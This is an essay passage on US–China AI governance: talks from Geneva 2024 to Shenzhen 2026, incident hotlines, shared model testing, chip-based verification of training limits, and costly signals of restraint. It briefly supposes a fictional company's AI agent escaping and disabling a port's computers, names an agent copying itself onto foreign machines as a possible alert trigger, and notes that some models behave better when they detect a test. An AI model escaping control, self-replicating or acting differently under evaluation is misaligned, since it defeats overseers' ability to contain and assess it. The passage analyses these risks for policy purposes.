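Better information could quickly correct the belief that China has no AI rules. The fear that China will race ahead with its most powerful models is harder to address, because Chinese law barely covers those models before their release, so outsiders can learn little about them by studying it. They would have to talk to the people who build and oversee the models, test the models themselves, or inspect the data centers where they run, and most of that would require Beijing's agreement.

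### Translations and meetings of experts

The cheapest remedy is to translate foreign rules quickly and track how officials apply them. The American government sold the public its own translations of foreign news through its World News Connection service until the end of 2013. Today many English versions of Chinese AI rules come from university centers and newsletters.

A good tracker would also record whether a document is legally binding, how the final text differs from the draft, and how long companies wait for approval. A congressional aide could then quickly learn that China tests chatbots before launch but doesn't test models that companies don't release. But the aide could still pass on only the half that suited their boss, and people who distrust the Chinese Communist Party may assume the published rules are for show.

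Unofficial meetings of experts can reveal what a legal text leaves out, such as which rules regulators care about most. They can also show that both sides share worries about AI. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Beijing and agreed on several "red lines." One was that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

This kind of persuasion has a Cold War precedent. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the American argument that missile defenses would feed the arms race. Five years later Moscow signed a treaty limiting such defenses. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives some of the credit to Soviet scientists who had discussed the problem with American colleagues and then made the case at home. But the United States had begun building its own defenses in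 the meantime, which gave Moscow a more ordinary reason to accept a limit. The method also depends on experts whom leaders listen to, and an expert who returns with reassuring news about the rival may look naive or disloyal.

### Two accounts of the same meetings

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They never held a second round under President Biden, although Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with people.

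Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI again in New York on September 20, 2026. Xinhua, China's official news agency, mentioned the discussion in one sentence at the end of a report on trade (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). That overlooks the Geneva talks, unless the ministry was counting only talks with the Trump administration.

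On September 24, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." He may have meant only that neither government wanted a joint agreement, but he was wrong if he meant that Beijing was as reluctant to regulate AI as he was.

The White House then announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. In a fact sheet quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it promised that "the next exchange will occur by November 2026." China's foreign ministry confirmed the plans in a one-page statement, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

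It is unclear whether the dialogue met on time. Yonhap understood the date to mean the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, and Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on November 19, but they had only about an hour for all topics, including trade and Taiwan (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Neither the Chinese account of the meeting nor Bessent's remarks the next day mention a separate session on AI.

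After Shenzhen, Trump told NBC News that he and Xi agreed it was good to have at least minimal guardrails. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to a Danish report, B.T.'s *Trump* (2026). The same day, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first says Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then says AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions." These are different promises, because an army could keep the second while letting AI make thousands of small decisions without human involvement. Over a week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of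 military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither guardrails nor a military agreement. It still uses the term "artificial intelligence," although the White House had announced in September that both countries would switch to "super intelligence."

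| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised the misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI |
| New York, September 20, 2026 | Proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security | Held "dialogues on AI-related issues" |
| Washington, September 24, 2026 | Set up a dialogue and an incident channel | The same, in less detail |
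| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | Agreed on minimal guardrails and human involvement in military decisions | Xi urged closer coordination to keep AI under human control |

The incident channel is the firmest result, because both governments announced it and either would be embarrassed to be caught ignoring it. A promise that only Washington has described constrains Beijing much less. Xi's public statements are consistent with Bessent's version, but also with Xi having agreed to nothing specific.

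### Warning the other side about an accident

Suppose an AI agent built by Heron, the fictional company in Hangzhou, escapes and shuts down the computers at an American port. Officials in Washington would have to decide whether China had attacked them. Xiao warns that a government could mistake a malfunction for a coordinated attack, and that AI works so fast that officials would have little time to find out. A prompt call from Beijing could prevent that mistake, especially if it came with technical records. A call without them would be much less useful, since an attacker would also say it was an accident.

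Bessent said on November 10 that the U.S.-China AI dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would count (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November, the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

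In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union made a more specific promise to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. A similar AI agreement could list a few triggers, such as an agent copying itself onto foreign computers or the theft of a very powerful model.

A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary, according to the Pentagon. Each side also has reasons not to report its own accidents, such as a model escaping, because doing so would mean admitting a weakness and may reveal how capable the model is.

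An incident channel could stop a crisis without doing much to reduce the pressure to race. If US officials learn that Heron's agent escaped by accident, they will know that China didn't attack, but they will also have reason to think Heron was careless.

### Shared tests and inspections

Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. They could also run the same tests on the same model and compare results. This would give each side more direct evidence about the other's safeguards than reading the other's rules would.

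Americans can already test China's open models without permission. Chinese officials can't examine the inner workings of closed American models unless the companies help, so China would have more to gain from an exchange, and the United States might refuse for that reason. Shared tests can also mislead, since a government could submit a safer model and withhold a more dangerous one, and some models behave better when they detect a test. The results would reveal capability as well as safety, and in some theoretical models of races, revealing capability leads both sides to cut more corners.

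Amodei proposed a sequence of steps to the UN Security Council on September 23. Roytburg reports that Amodei would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. The first step should be easy because most countries have already renounced biological weapons. Verification matters most because a country can break its commitment in secret, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons program.

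The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit worked out how inspectors might verify limits on training in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model. The scheme has three parts:

1. Software built into AI chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the model that the chips are training.
2. The developer keeps a record of each large training run, and inspectors check whether the snapshots match it.
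3. Governments track the sale of chips, so nobody can quietly collect enough of them for a secret run.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a forbidden project used 1% of the chips in a data center and each check was reliable, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it. But checks at known data centers can't find a project in an unknown one, so the scheme depends heavily on tracking chips.

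China's AI chips are getting harder to track. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy as it tried to build its own. American sales records don't include chips that China makes for itself, so export controls that push China toward its own chips make a future agreement harder to verify.

Limits on deployment would be even harder to check. A permitted chatbot and Heron's hacking model could use the same chips in much the same way. To tell them apart, inspectors might have to examine the models' outputs, which would expose customers' data and company secrets.

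### Cheap and costly signals

China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. China's legislature ratified the founding agreement on November 6 (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). Roytburg says China is offering developing countries a way to share AI rather than let a few American companies dominate it. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology," an apparent reference to American chip controls.

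Founding this organization gives little evidence of China's restraint, because a reckless China would want it as much as a cautious one would. It may help poorer countries and win China friends, but it doesn't slow any Chinese developer. An American official who thinks there is a 40% chance that China is cautious about dangerous AI should keep roughly the same estimate.

Letting foreign inspectors into a large Chinese data center would be a costly signal. Suppose a cautious China would do this with probability 0.3 and a reckless one with probability 0.03. If China let inspectors in, the official's estimate of the probability that it is cautious should rise from 0.4 to 0.87.

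The best American example comes from companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed their AI development in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), and Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down before and would do so again. A real slowdown puts a company with strong competitors at a disadvantage. But outsiders can't easily see how much either company slowed, and neither can make promises for the American government. Chinese officials had also just watched Amodei call for both caution and tighter chip controls.

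Trump gave up nothing by making his remark about minimal guardrails. Washington could send a stronger signal by requiring both companies to slow down and letting outsiders confirm that they had.

### Does correcting a belief change policy views?

Without an experiment on beliefs about a rival's AI rules, the best evidence comes from research on other subjects, and it is mixed.

Climate policy is the closest parallel, since it also involves restraint that a rival might not match. Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer ran survey experiments in the United States and China for a 2019 article in *Nature Climate Change*. They found that learning that other countries had failed to keep their commitments did little to reduce support for the Paris climate agreement. If people think about AI the same way, telling them that China is stricter than they assumed won't matter much, because their support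 for rules never depended on what China does. However, many people fear that a country could dominate the world by getting ahead in AI, which few fear about a country that burns more coal.

Corrections can work better when people fear an attack. A 2022 study by Joseph Mernyk and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated how much the other party supported political violence. Telling them the true figures reduced their own willingness to engage in violence by 44%, and a follow-up survey about a month later still found lower support for it. This resembles an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint too. But the study concerned fellow citizens, and participants had little reason to suspect the other party of faking a survey, while Americans might well suspect Beijing of faking its restraint.

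People can also accept a fact without changing their policy views. Americans tend to overestimate how many immigrants live in the country, but in a series of experiments by Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin, giving them the correct number did little to change their attitudes toward immigration. The same could happen with facts about China's filing system.

All of these experiments involved members of the public, and most gave them a fact only once. Officials hear about China every day, often from people with an interest in persuading them, so the effect of a single correction may fade faster for them. A standing dialogue might work better because it would keep supplying new information.

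### What skeptics expect

Skeptics worry that a rival can use talks to stall. A government that wanted to catch up could keep developing AI while attending every meeting and agreeing that AI should stay under human control. This is a serious objection to any deal in which America slows down while it waits for China, but it has less force against the current talks, which don't require either side to slow down. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

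The talks may also depend on who is ahead. In May 2026 Bessent said he doubted China would be discussing AI guardrails with the United States if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, China might lose interest once it caught up, just when Americans most wanted to know what it was doing. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes bold joint action very difficult.

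Secret programs are a problem for all of these remedies. An inspection can clear only the site inspected, and someone who already distrusts China can always suspect there is another. Supporters of verification reply that an agreement only has to make cheating slow and risky enough that the other side could respond in time. How much cheating an agreement can tolerate depends on how quickly a secret project could turn a small lead into a decisive one, and experts disagree about that.

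Accurate information may also reveal less restraint than people hoped. Someone who thinks China already limits its most dangerous AI may reasonably become more willing to race after learning that it doesn't. The facts are still worth sharing, because a policy based on imaginary Chinese limits could fail badly. They would also give American negotiators something specific to ask for, such as mandatory tests of powerful models that companies use only internally. The negotiators would have to offer the same in return, because the United States doesn't require such tests either.
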